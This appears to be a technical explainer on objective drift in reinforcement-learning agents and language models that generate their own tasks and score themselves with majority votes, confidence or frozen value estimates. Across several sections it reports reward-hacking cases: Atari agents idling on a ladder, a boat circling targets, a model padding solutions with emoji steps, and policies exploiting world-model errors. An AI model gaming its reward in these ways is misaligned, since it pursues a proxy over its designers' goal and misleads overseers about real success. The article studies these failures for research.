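# Objective drift in agents that train on their own tasks and score themselves

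## How an agent can keep training after its reward stops

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. After the agent acts, it receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well the action turned out, and a learning rule makes well-rewarded actions more likely. The reward normally comes from a source that the agent's learning does not change, such as a human label, the rules of a game or the real output of a program. This external reward can run out because labels cost money and, on hard enough problems, nobody knows the right answer. An agent can still keep training if it writes its own tasks and scores its own attempts, and researchers have recently built many language models that do one or both. The risk is objective drift, in which the outcomes that the training loop rewards, or that the agent pursues, may move away from the original objective during training.

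### Policy, reward and value

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions: it gives each possible action a probability in each situation, or state. For a language model the state is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, γ is 0.99. A reward of 1 then counts for 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the quicker route scores slightly higher. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there under its current policy. The agent doesn't know this value, so it has to learn a value estimate from the rewards it has seen.

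A policy-gradient method changes the policy's parameters θ directly, one small step at a time:

θ ← θ + α · M · ∇ log π(a|s)

The last term is the direction in parameter space that makes the action just taken, a, more likely in state s. The learning rate α sets the size of the step. M measures how good the action was. A positive M makes the action more likely, and a negative M makes it less likely. In REINFORCE, the basic version, M is the return. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists several other quantities that can be used as M, including the estimated value of the action and the advantage, which is how much better the action did than the agent's estimate for that state. Methods that learn a value estimate alongside the policy are called actor-critic methods.

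So even in ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent often uses its own estimates where one would expect the reward. Real rewards correct those estimates as long as they keep arriving. When the rewards stop, training can continue because the formula still works with any number in place of M.

### One turn of the closed loop

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes the full loop for one kind of problem, predicting what a short Python program prints. A single language model, given two different prompts, acts as both the task generator, which writes problems, and the solver, which attempts them. With every outside check switched off, one turn of the loop goes like this.

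1. The task generator writes a program and an input for it, and claims an answer.
2. A task filter decides whether the problem enters the training pool. In its loosest setting it admits anything readable.
3. The solver attempts a problem from the pool 16 times.
4. An internal scorer marks each attempt. Here it is simple agreement: an answer that k of the 16 attempts share earns k/16.
5. The task generator earns 1 minus the solver's pass rate over 8 fresh attempts, so harder tasks pay more. "Pass" here means matching the answer that the generator claimed in step 1.
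6. A policy-gradient step updates the model on both sets of scores.

The changed model then writes the next tasks and casts the next votes.

This can reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose a program prints 9, but 12 of the 16 attempts give 7 and 4 give 9. Each wrong attempt earns 12/16, or 0.75, each correct one earns 4/16, or 0.25, and the average is 0.625. Pu and colleagues use an update rule called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which sets M by comparing each attempt's score with its group's average. The wrong attempts score above average and the correct ones below, so the update makes 7 more likely. Once all 16 attempts give 7, every score equals the average, M is zero, and learning on that problem stops with the wrong answer in place. The scores would have been the same if 7 had been correct.

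Agreement is only one possible internal scorer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides the scorers that need no answer key into two families. Some measure agreement among several attempts, and others measure the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to its own words. A value estimate or a learned judge can also serve as an internal scorer.

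### What "the reward has stopped" can mean

An agent's reward can stop in at least three ways: someone records zeros, no one records anything, or a learned substitute supplies the rewards instead. Each affects training differently.

*How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways to handle missing rewards when training simulated robots. The robots learn from stored records, each containing a state, an action, the next state and, if someone has labelled it, a reward. A researcher can leave out the unlabelled records, assign them a reward of zero, or fit a reward function to the labelled records and use it to estimate the missing rewards.

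A training algorithm treats a recorded zero as evidence that the action earned nothing. In plain REINFORCE, a run of zeros makes M zero and the policy doesn't change. In an actor-critic method, if the value estimate was 0.6 and the episode ends with a recorded 0, the advantage is −0.6, and the update discourages an action that may have been good. Even so, Yu and colleagues found that replacing missing rewards with zeros often worked well, sometimes better than using a learned reward function. It helped when the unlabelled behaviour was mediocre (so that zero was nearly true), when labelled and unlabelled records covered the same situations, or when tasks were long and unlabelled data plentiful. But the real labels stayed in the training set throughout. If an agent's new rewards are all zero, for example because a broken score feed defaults to zero, its new data contains no real labels, so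 the result is little reason to expect training to go well.

If no one records anything, the formula has no M, and the policy changes only if some other signal drives it. The agent in *Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents* (2026) learns this way. It gets no reward. Instead, it predicts its next observation, and its policy is trained to reduce the prediction error. This signal still depends on the environment, which supplies the observation that the prediction is compared with. *AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) also starts with an environment that has states, actions and transition rules but no reward function. However, its agent explores, turns what it finds into tasks, keeps the solutions it came across as reference answers, and builds its own reward from them.

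That last approach replaces the missing signal with a learned substitute. These substitutes vary widely in how much they depend on anything outside the agent. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) fits a reward function to labelled data and uses it to label the rest, so the substitute still depends on earlier external rewards. He and colleagues classify R-Zero, SQLM and SeRL, three language-model systems that train on self-written problems, as scoring the solver by a majority vote of its own attempts. That scorer changes with every update to the solver, and objective drift mostly concerns substitutes like this, which are less constrained by external rewards.

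### Most "zero data" systems keep an outside check

"Zero data" usually means that no human wrote the training problems. Training usually still relies on some standard that the agent cannot alter. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that made the phrase popular. In that system, a Python interpreter runs every program the agent writes and supplies the correct answer, so He and colleagues class the reward as external.

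The check can also be in the filter that selects programs for training, where it is less obvious. In one of Pu and colleagues' stable configurations, agreement alone scores the solver's answers, but the filter admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. The interpreter therefore determines what the model trains on, even though it never scores an answer.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and finds that nearly all of them study systems that improve against a fixed evaluator, with a human auditing the results. It also ranks the available signals from most to least reliable: proof checkers and other formal verifiers, program execution and tests, learned judges, and the model's own confidence or consistency. Systems with more reliable signals seem to have improved more, though the survey presents this as a qualitative pattern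 and not a measured law. An agent's success when an interpreter runs its code is therefore weak evidence about what happens without one.

### Three things called "the objective"

Reinforcement learning researchers usually treat an agent's goal and its reward as the same thing. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) quotes the standard statement of this view from Sutton and Barto's textbook, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising expected cumulative reward. This is mostly harmless when a designer fixes the reward in advance. But in a closed loop, it conflates the score that the loop maximises, the ranking of outcomes that the scorer would give, and the goal the agent pursues through its behaviour.

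Training can reverse how a scorer ranks two answers without changing the scoring formula. When an answer's score is the share of 16 attempts that agree on it, the formula stays fixed, but training changes the policy that produces the attempts. If 12 of the 16 attempts give 7, the scorer ranks 7 above 9. Training on other programs may then change how the model handles, say, integer division, so that most attempts give 9 and the scorer ranks 9 above 7.

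The agent's behaviour can also change while the ranking stays the same. He et al. analyse majority-vote training on the assumption that the winning answer never changes, which they report holds when the number of attempts is large enough. The policy then assigns more and more probability to that answer. This moves the agent towards the original objective if the first majority was right, and away from it otherwise.

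The pursued goal is harder to identify, because it includes what the agent would do in situations that training never covered. Two different goals can lead to the same answer on every training task, so they earn identical scores and the training loop doesn't favour either one. A judge model can also start ranking answers differently after it is retrained, but the agent will behave as before until it has had enough updates on the new scores.

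Most of the experiments count correct answers to checkable problems. If a model starts getting Python puzzles wrong, its accuracy has fallen, but the scores don't show whether it has also acquired a different goal. Testing for that change requires situations where the old goal and the suspected new one would lead to different actions, and where the agent is clearly capable of either.

To express part of the distinction in symbols, Zhai and colleagues write J_target for the expected return on the tasks people care about, under the true reward, and J_train for the expected return on the agent's own tasks, under its own reward. The agent maximises J_train as a way to raise J_target, and whether this works depends entirely on how good the self-made tasks and rewards are. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) makes the same point about proxy rewards in general, arguing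 that the agent drifts from the goal to the extent that the proxy diverges from it. Its remedy is to tie the reward to outcomes. Each work cycle begins by checking how many days the real-world metrics have been flat, and past a threshold the evaluator rejects cycles that produced only more analysis.

All of this measures drift from the original objective, which may itself become outdated. A loop can stay stable and score itself honestly, and so show no drift, while optimising something no longer worth optimising. Chen and colleagues call this "frame lock-in".

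### How to measure drift

The reward-accuracy gap, which Pu and colleagues call the intrinsic-grounded gap, is the internal score minus the true success rate on the same tasks. If a solver's attempts agree 95% of the time and 40% of its answers are correct, the gap is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. Computing the gap requires an answer key, so experimenters can track it but an agent in a fully closed loop cannot. Interpreting it also requires knowing the accuracy, because a solver with 40% agreement and 40% correct answers has a gap of zero but is no better at the task than the first. The gap can also widen because the model has grown more certain while its accuracy is unchanged.

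KL divergence from the starting model measures how far the output probabilities have moved, regardless of direction. For a policy π and a starting model π₀, it is the sum, over all possible outputs, of π · log(π/π₀). If a model starts by giving two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, and ends at 95% and 5%, the divergence is 0.95 · ln(0.95/0.60) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.40), or about 0.33, whether the favoured answer is right or wrong. Many training methods subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward, as a KL penalty, which discourages large changes whether they make the model better or worse.

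The remaining measure is performance on held-out tasks, which the loop neither wrote nor trained on. He and colleagues use American mathematics competitions, sampling 32 solutions per problem and averaging the results. This comes closest to measuring whether the agent still does what its designers wanted, at least where they wanted correct answers. But the choice of held-out tasks can change the conclusion.

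Pu and colleagues gradually loosened their filter. At 5% leakage, when it let through 5% of the programs it should have rejected, the reward-accuracy gap on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while validation accuracy fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Between 20% and 40% leakage, accuracy on held-out problems of the kind the model was training on fell from 0.651 to 0.004. A broader average that included easier and different tasks was still 0.329 at 40% leakage, compared with 0.313 before training, so anyone watching only that average would have thought the model had improved slightly.

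## What happens to a learned value function without new rewards

A value estimate is the easiest internal scorer to analyse because its update rule is a one-line formula. Researchers have spent years testing agents that keep updating value estimates without gathering new outcomes. Most of those agents played games or controlled simulated robots, and their training data usually still contained real rewards, so an agent with no rewards at all is at a greater disadvantage.

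### Updating values on a stream of zeros

The usual way to learn a value estimate is temporal-difference (TD) learning. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives a reward r, the update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α · [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The target is r + γV(s′), and the TD error, the term in square brackets, is the target minus the current estimate. This kind of update is called bootstrapping because the target contains another estimate.

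Suppose the policy stays fixed and every recorded reward is zero. (Leaving r out of the formula has the same effect.) Set α to 1 and update every state at once, which makes one sweep. Each new value is γ times the average old value of the states that could come next. If P is the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, then after k sweeps

V_k = (γP)^k V₀

An average cannot exceed its largest input, so values shrink at least as fast as γ^k over k sweeps. With γ = 0.99, at most 37% of the largest value remains after 100 sweeps and 0.7% after 500. With α = 0.1, the same loss can take ten times as many sweeps. These figures and the small worked examples that follow are original derivations, not published results.

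Averaging also changes how states rank, because it doesn't shrink every value in the same proportion. Suppose there are two rooms with two states each. From any state, the agent has a 45% chance of moving to each state in its own room, including the one it is in, and a 5% chance of moving to each state in the other room. The starting values are 1 and 0 in room A, and 0.6 and 0.6 in room B. After one sweep with a discount factor of 0.99, both states in room A are worth 0.505 and both in room B are worth 0.584, so the state that started highest now ranks below both states in room B. After 20 sweeps, all four values are close to 0.45, and the rooms differ by less than 0.001. The differences that last longest are between regions the agent rarely crosses between, and they reflect how the agent moves between states and have little to do with what was once rewarded.

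In *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, Lyle and Rowland (2021) solve a continuous-time version of the TD update exactly. Under simplifying assumptions about P, they prove that the direction of the remaining error converges to the constant vector, which has the same value in every state. If several value functions train in parallel from different starting points, together they also come to span the next most persistent patterns in P. An agent with no reward signal therefore still picks up information about how its environment changes from state to state.

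Monte Carlo learning, by contrast, trains on complete observed returns and doesn't bootstrap. In Lyle and Rowland's solution for it, values move in a straight line from their initial to their final values. When all returns are zero, the values shrink by the same proportion and their ranking stays the same, so the scrambling comes from bootstrapping.

In a plain policy-gradient method, M shrinks along with the values, so the values have less effect on the policy. Some methods use only the sign of M, so a value function that has shrunk to 0.7% of its original size still changes the policy as much as before, based on whatever ranking remains.

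Without discounting (γ = 1) or end states, the values in the two-room example stop shrinking and average out to 0.55 in every state, so the agent has no reason to prefer one state to another.

A learned value function can keep its meaning without new rewards if the values of its end states are held fixed. For example, suppose a corridor has three cells between an exit worth 0 and an exit worth 1, and these two outcomes were recorded before the rewards stopped. The agent steps left or right with equal probability, and there is no discounting. Whatever values the cells start with, TD updates bring them to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which are the chances of reaching the good exit. If the policy changes so that the agent steps right two times in three, further updates move the values to 0.53, 0.80 and 0.93, which are the chances of reaching the good exit under the new policy. The two recorded outcomes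 act as an outside check, and stability results for self-scoring loops rely on similar fixed references. However, the updates will not reveal whether the good exit has since stopped being good.

### What maximising adds

So far the policy has been fixed. An agent that is still learning wants to know which action is best, and for that it can estimate Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s. The widely used Q-learning algorithm bootstraps from the best-looking next action, with the target

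r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the possible next actions a′. This introduces a bias even when the individual errors are fair. Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The average error is zero, but the largest of the ten estimates is too high by about 1.54 on average. With two actions the figure is 0.56, and with a hundred it is 2.51.

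Bootstrapping passes the overestimate on to earlier states, where another maximum adds to it. If every sweep leaves fresh, independent errors of the same size on ten equally good actions, the bias b, measured in standard deviations of those errors, settles where b = γ(b + 1.54), which is about 152 at γ = 0.99. This is an idealisation, because real errors are neither independent nor equally large, but it shows that recording zero rewards does not guarantee low value estimates. The γ^k shrinkage holds for Q-learning too if the updates add no new errors, because a maximum cannot exceed the largest number in it. Training a neural network constantly adds new errors, because an update to one state also changes the estimates for others.

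### Acting on an error corrects it only if the outcome is visible

In ordinary reinforcement learning, overestimates tend to correct themselves. Suppose an agent estimates that a slot machine pays 1.5 on average, but the true average is 0. The agent picks that machine because it has the highest estimate, gets payouts around 0, and lowers its estimate. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) calls this corrective feedback.

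The agent corrects its estimate of a machine's value by playing the machine and seeing the payout. If it can't see a payout and fills in its own prediction of 1.5, the target equals the estimate and the error is zero, so the agent can play forever without learning anything. If a broken feed records zeros instead, the estimate for the bad machine correctly falls to zero, but so do the estimates for good machines.

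The early evidence on missing feedback comes from agents that learn from a fixed dataset. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, trained a standard actor-critic agent to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, without letting it act in the simulator. They used three datasets:

- the full million-step history of another agent that explored with a lot of random noise;
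- the experience of a second agent training at the same time, so that both learned from identical data;
- a million steps from an agent that was already trained.

In all three cases the new agent did much worse than the one that had produced the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The failure was particularly clear with the expert data. The new agent soon chose actions that the expert had never taken, because its network had assigned them high values and the dataset contained no examples that could correct those estimates.

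Fujimoto and colleagues prove that in small problems, where the agent keeps a separate value for each state and action, Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the optimal values for a different environment. In that environment, taking any action missing from the data ends the episode and gives a reward equal to the action's initial value estimate. The estimate for an untried action therefore never changes, and if it started high, the agent keeps preferring that action.

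They proposed restricting the agent to actions resembling those in the data. In a follow-up on Atari games, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), the best-performing algorithms also had stable value estimates, while most of the others performed worse than the agent that had gathered the data.

Kumar and colleagues found that fresh outcomes are sometimes not enough to correct a learned value function. Their example is a small decision tree in which rewards arrive only at the leaves. Each run starts at the root, so the agent updates the root often and any particular leaf rarely. It therefore bootstraps values near the root from leaf values that are still wrong. The network also shares parameters between states, so a bad update in one place can make a correct value elsewhere wrong. They prove that in one family of environments, the number of updates Q-learning needs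 grows exponentially with the depth of the problem, even though the network can represent the correct values almost perfectly. Their method gives more weight to transitions whose targets are likely to be accurate. On several robotic tasks, its final success rate was 50% higher than that of a standard algorithm.

Later work put less blame on overestimation. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) paired an active agent, which played Atari games, with a passive one that made the same updates on the same data but never chose an action in training. Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn well. In about 12 of them, its value estimates were far too high, and the error grew with training. When they replaced its bootstrapped targets with the active agent's, the overestimation disappeared, but the passive agent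 still failed in all but the easiest games. They conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem, but that the cause is how neural networks extrapolate to actions that the data rarely covers.

Another of their experiments more closely resembles an agent whose reward stops partway through training. They made a copy of a trained agent with the same weights. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on the original's play. The copy's performance fell quickly in all but the easiest games, even from a nearly optimal start. So an agent can lose a skill by training further on examples of that skill, even when every reward is recorded correctly.

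The passive agent's shortfall was much smaller when 10% to 20% of its training data came from its own play, and it disappeared at 50%. In these experiments, however, the game scored that play. An agent in a closed loop generates all of its own data but receives no real scores, so the result is weak evidence about whether self-generated data would help there.

### Using an old value estimate as the reward

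When the rewards stop, an agent could stop updating V and base a reward on the frozen estimate. Freezing V prevents the shrinking and averaging described above. The agent still needs a way to turn the estimate into a reward, and two methods that look similar have very different effects.

One method pays the agent for the change in value at each step:

F(s, s′) = γV(s′) − V(s)

Summing these payments over H steps, with the usual discounting, cancels everything except the ends:

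γ^H · V(s_H) − V(s₀)

If V is bounded, the first term vanishes as H grows. This leaves −V(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started, so over an infinite horizon every policy earns the same return, and this reward alone gives the agent nothing to optimise. Adding it to a real reward, a technique called potential-based shaping, can speed up learning by rewarding progress, while leaving the preferences among policies unchanged. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) traces the result that preferences stay unchanged to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell.

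The other method rewards the agent with V(s′), the full value of whatever state it reaches. To compare the two methods, suppose an agent is holding a key next to a locked door. Opening the door used to give a reward of 1 and end the episode, so V(key) = 1 and the end state has value 0. Now the external reward is gone, γ is 0.9, and the agent can open the door or stay where it is.

| Reward used in training | Stay with the key forever | Open the door now |
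|---|---|---|
| V(s′) at each step | 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 | 0 |
| γV(s′) − V(s) at each step | −0.1 − 0.09 − … = −1 | −1 |
| Real reward plus V(s′) | 10 | 1 |
| Real reward plus γV(s′) − V(s) | −1 | 0 |

An agent that earns V at each step will never open the door. The key had value only because it could open the door, but the new reward makes holding the key the goal. Restoring the real reward doesn't help, because holding the key is still worth 10 and opening the door only 1. If the designers add V to the real reward with a weight w, the agent prefers to keep the key for any w above 0.1.

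The mistake also grows if the agent repeats it. After the agent trains with V(key) = 1 as the reward, an accurate new value estimate for the key is 10. Using 10 as the next reward gives an estimate of 100, and so on.

The difference method gives equal returns only over an infinite horizon or when an episode ends in a state worth 0. If training cuts every attempt off after ten steps, staying with the key earns 0.9¹⁰ − 1, or about −0.65, which is better than the −1 for opening the door. Actor-critic methods can also use the one-step difference directly as M, without adding the later differences. Opening the door then has M = −1 and staying has M = −0.1, so the update moves probability towards staying. The same shift occurs if a broken feed records zeros while V still reflects the old reward. Further zeros will eventually bring V(key) down to 0 and end this shift, but by then the agent may have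 stopped opening the door, and nothing in the updates will reverse that.

An agent that also saved its action values can do better by using the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), as its reward. Opening the door has Q = 1 and an advantage of 0. Waiting one step before opening it has Q = 0.9 and an advantage of −0.1, so an agent rewarded with the advantage at each step opens the door at once. According to Marklund and colleagues, Knox and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that using the exact optimal advantage as the reward preserves the optimal policies. They also found that agents did poorly in practice when the learned reward only approximated the advantage. How well a frozen advantage preserves the old objective therefore depends on how accurate the old estimates were, and the experiments on fixed datasets give little reason to trust those estimates for actions the agent rarely tried.

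### How means become ends

Marklund and colleagues study the key-and-door mistake in a more general form. They distinguish terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people want because they lead to something else. A reward function r should express only the terminal goals, while the value function V* reflects both. They say that a proxy reward r̂ conflates the two if, after rescaling and shifting, it equals

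(1 − β) · r + β · V*

for some β above 0 and at most 1. Paying V* alone is the extreme case, β = 1.

Their main example has three states. The reward is 0 in the common state, −1 in the instrumental state and a large value M in the terminal-goal state (this M is not the multiplier in the policy gradient). At each step in the common state, the agent has only a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental state. From the instrumental state, it can stay or move to the goal state, which sends it back to the common state.

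If ε is 0.01 and the proxy mistakenly gives the instrumental state a reward of M/20, a full round trip takes about 102 steps and collects 1.05M, or about 0.01M per step. Staying at the instrumental state collects 0.05M per step, so the agent stays, and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible. The paper proves that for any fixed minimum amount of conflation, however small, this happens once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

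The failure occurs only if the highly rewarded state is hard to revisit and the agent can often visit another state that has high value but below-average reward. The key-and-door example meets both conditions, because the door ends the episode and the agent can hold the key indefinitely.

A frozen value estimate is one source of conflation between reward and value, but Marklund and colleagues are mainly concerned with another, learning a reward function from human choices. Suppose people compare two moves by each move's reward plus the value of the state it leads to. The standard method assumes that people compare rewards alone. Given unlimited data on single moves from the same state, it learns a reward function equal to V* plus a constant, which ranks policies exactly as if V* were the reward. The agent would then train on a value function, even though everyone involved believed they had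 given it a reward.

Something like this happened in a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, where Atari agents trained on reward functions learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a ladder leads towards a key, one agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, collecting learned reward without finishing the level. In Private Eye, an agent paced left and right below a suspect's window, though the learned function also seems to have given reward for near misses, which is a separate fault. Hand-written rewards can have the same problem. In a boat-racing game that rewarded hitting intermediate targets, the agent drove in circles to hit the same ones again. The formal definition of conflation is probably too strict to fit these cases exactly, as the paper that defines it acknowledges. But the agents pursued a different outcome from the one their designers wanted, which goes beyond getting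 worse at the task.

Language models can make the same mistake when solving mathematics problems. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to score each step of a solution. During training, a step counted as correct if at least one of eight continuations from that point reached the right answer. Each score therefore predicts whether the solution can still reach the right answer, which makes it close to a value estimate.

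The researchers then used the scores as extra rewards for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, while continuing to reward correct final answers. These are its accuracies on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems:

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90% |
| Correct answers only | 30.58% |
| Correct answers plus step scores | 11.16% |
| Correct answers plus differences between step scores | 30.68% |

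The 11.16% accuracy is from the first pass through the data, because accuracy fell further after that. The model had learned to write many short, useless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. Even a step that scores 0.12 adds to the return, which reached 146 for one such solution.

Rewarding each step with its own score minus the next step's score removes the incentive, because the intermediate scores cancel and leave only the first step's score. (Potential-based shaping uses the opposite sign, but its sum collapses in the same way.) The gain over rewarding correct answers alone was only 0.1 percentage points, though it rose to almost 0.9 when the researchers also capped high scores. The external reward stayed on throughout, so the experiment doesn't test what a model would learn from the differences alone, though the algebra suggests it would learn very little.

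*Stop Summation* (2025) reports a related failure, in which a model that was rewarded with the sum of its step scores learned to write only "thinking" steps and never solved the problem. Its fix is to use the lowest score among the remaining steps instead of the sum, so extra steps can't raise the reward.

### Training inside a learned world model

An agent can also generate new rewards by predicting them. A world model is a network that predicts what the agent would observe after each action. If another network predicts the reward, the agent can practise entirely on imagined sequences, called rollouts.

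Dreamer is a line of agents that train this way. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe Dreamer 4, which learned to play the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. Its training has three phases:

1. A world model learns to predict the video, given the player's mouse and keyboard actions.
2. The researchers add a policy that imitates the human players and a reward model that predicts the rewards for 20 tasks, which they derive from events logged in the recordings.
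3. The policy practises in imagined rollouts. The reward model scores them, and a new value estimate predicts the rewards that would come after each rollout ends.

The agent improves in the third phase even though it receives no external reward. Across 1,000 hour-long episodes in the real game, it made a stone pickaxe in more than 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. Compared with the imitating policy, the agent trained in imagination succeeded more often and reached milestones faster, with larger gains on the harder milestones.

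Dreamer 4 is the best evidence here that an agent can keep learning after its rewards stop. But its value estimate differs from the ones that shrank on recorded zeros, because its reward model keeps predicting rewards based on old ones. Those predictions work much like the fixed exits in the corridor. Starting every rollout from a recorded situation and applying a KL penalty for departing from the imitating policy also limit how far the policy can stray. These limits matter more because Dreamer 4 uses only the sign of the advantage, so a small but consistent error in the value estimate pushes the policy as strongly as a large one.

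The agent's training can only be as good as its predictions. A person playing inside Dreamer 4's world model could complete 14 of 16 test tasks, but inventory items were sometimes unclear or changed over time. A policy that learned to turn a worthless item into a valuable one could earn predicted rewards for it. The researchers do not report this happening, but they tried to prevent optimistic predictions by training the world model's dynamics on a uniform sample of the recordings rather than on clips selected because a player completed a task.

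Earlier agents did exploit such errors. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018) describes a game in which an agent must dodge monsters' fireballs. When the world model's randomness was set very low, the imagined monsters never fired, so a policy could do well in the imagined game and fail in the real one. Making the model more random made it harder to exploit. *World Models* (2018), an earlier paper on the same experiment, found that agents that did well in a more random imagined game generally did better in the normal one.

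*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves that random reward errors that average out to zero don't bias the REINFORCE update. They only add noise, which more rollouts reduce. But if a frozen reward model overrates an imagined state, it does so every time. More rollouts don't reduce that error, and they make the policy more likely to find the overrated state.

Small prediction errors also accumulate. If each imagined step has a 1% chance of going wrong, a 100-step rollout has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. Robotics researchers have encountered this when training policies that turn camera images and instructions into movements. *WoVR* (2026) found that errors in long rollouts could produce false signs of success, which training then rewards. It starts some rollouts close to the difficult moments of a task, especially where the current policy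 has failed, so that fewer errors build up before those moments. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead penalises stretches of a rollout that the world model appears to have made up.

*Dream to Remember* (2026) addresses a problem similar to the key and the door. Its agent earns a reward of 1 at every imagined step that a frozen classifier labels a success, so it could finish a task and keep collecting rewards. To prevent this, the researchers end the rollout once the classifier is more than 90% confident of success. They also chose not to train with predicted rewards in another, larger world model, because that model was not accurate enough for a policy to optimise against.

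Even with better starting points and penalties, a frozen model's predictions are worst in states it has seen less of, and the policy visits more of those states as it changes. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, describes World-VLA-Loop, a system that addresses this by feeding the updated policy's own rollouts back into the world model's training. Real rollouts restore the corrective feedback that a fixed dataset lacks, but the agent is then no longer learning from its own predictions alone.

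## Using the agent's own confidence or majority vote as reward

Dreamer 4 could practise on predicted rewards because its reward model had learned from real ones. Many language models now train on scores that require no past rewards. Some scores reward the model for giving its most common answer across several attempts at a problem, and others reward it for text it was confident about. This can work because a model's consistent answers are more often right. But every update changes the model that produces the scores, so consistent answers can stop being more likely to be right as training continues.

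### The main scores

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At step t it gives each possible next token a probability, and π_t stands for that set of probabilities. For a solution made of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the main scores are:

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if the solution's final answer is the most common among N attempts, otherwise 0 |
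| Agreement | k/N, where k of the N attempts give the solution's answer |
| Self-certainty | (1/T) · Σ KL(U ‖ π_t) |
| Negative entropy | −(1/T) · Σ H(π_t) |
| Average log-probability | (1/T) · Σ log π_t(y_t) |
| Sequence probability | π₁(y₁) · π₂(y₂) · … · π_T(y_T) |

The sums run over all T tokens. H is the entropy, −Σ π_t log π_t, which is 0 when one token has all the probability and highest when every token has the same probability. U is the distribution that gives every token the same probability, so self-certainty measures how far the model's next-token distribution is from U.

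The "majority" answer is the one the model gives most often across its attempts, so it can come from just 13% of them if the rest are split among enough different answers. Researchers call it a pseudo-label because training treats it as correct even though the model produced it.

He and colleagues call all of these scores intrinsic because they come from the model's own outputs. Their other category is external rewards. It covers rewards from unlabelled text, such as a reward for predicting how a real document continues, and rewards from tasks whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as integrals. They also count self-verification as external, even though the model being trained judges its own solutions.

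### Why the model becomes more certain of what it already favoured

Training on these scores leads to sharpening, which means that the model becomes more certain of the answers it already favoured. The simplest case is a single problem with a fixed reward r of 1 for solutions that reach the favoured answer and 0 for all others. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model π₀, so β sets the strength of the KL penalty. The best policy is then

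π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(1/β), which is 7.39 at β = 0.5. If the model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time, the odds of that answer are 0.67. They rise to 4.93, which is a probability of 83%. A correct answer that started at 30% falls to about 8%.

The policy stops there if the penalty always uses the starting model as its reference. If the reference is reset to the current model after each round, the odds of the wrong answer grow by the same factor every round, and its probability reaches 97% after two rounds and 99.6% after three.

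He and colleagues prove that, in majority voting with a moving reference, the probability of the first majority answer converges to 1 if the winning answer never changes and every update covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance to the best policy. If every update covered the full distance, the probability left for other answers would eventually shrink by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round. To check these two assumptions, they trained on four problems separately, with 1,024 attempts per step. On one problem, the winning answer's share rose from 12.7% at the first step to 39.4% at the tenth and 99.8% at the fiftieth. The share ended above 98% on all four problems, and the winning answer never changed.

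The proof covers only majority voting. For scores such as sequence probability, the paper offers a proof sketch that depends on more probable outputs always getting a higher reward. Self-certainty doesn't have that property, so the evidence that it leads to sharpening is mostly experimental.

### When the model makes only a few attempts

With few attempts, the winning answer varies by chance. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out the average update for three attempts at a problem with two possible answers, A and B. Let p be the probability of A, and let z = log(p/(1 − p)) be the quantity that training changes. Under REINFORCE, the mean update, before multiplying by the learning rate, is

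F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The last factor comes from the vote. An attempt that answers A earns the reward unless both other attempts answer B, so its probability of reward is 1 − (1 − p)². An attempt that answers B earns the reward with probability 1 − p². Subtracting the second probability from the first gives 2p − 1.

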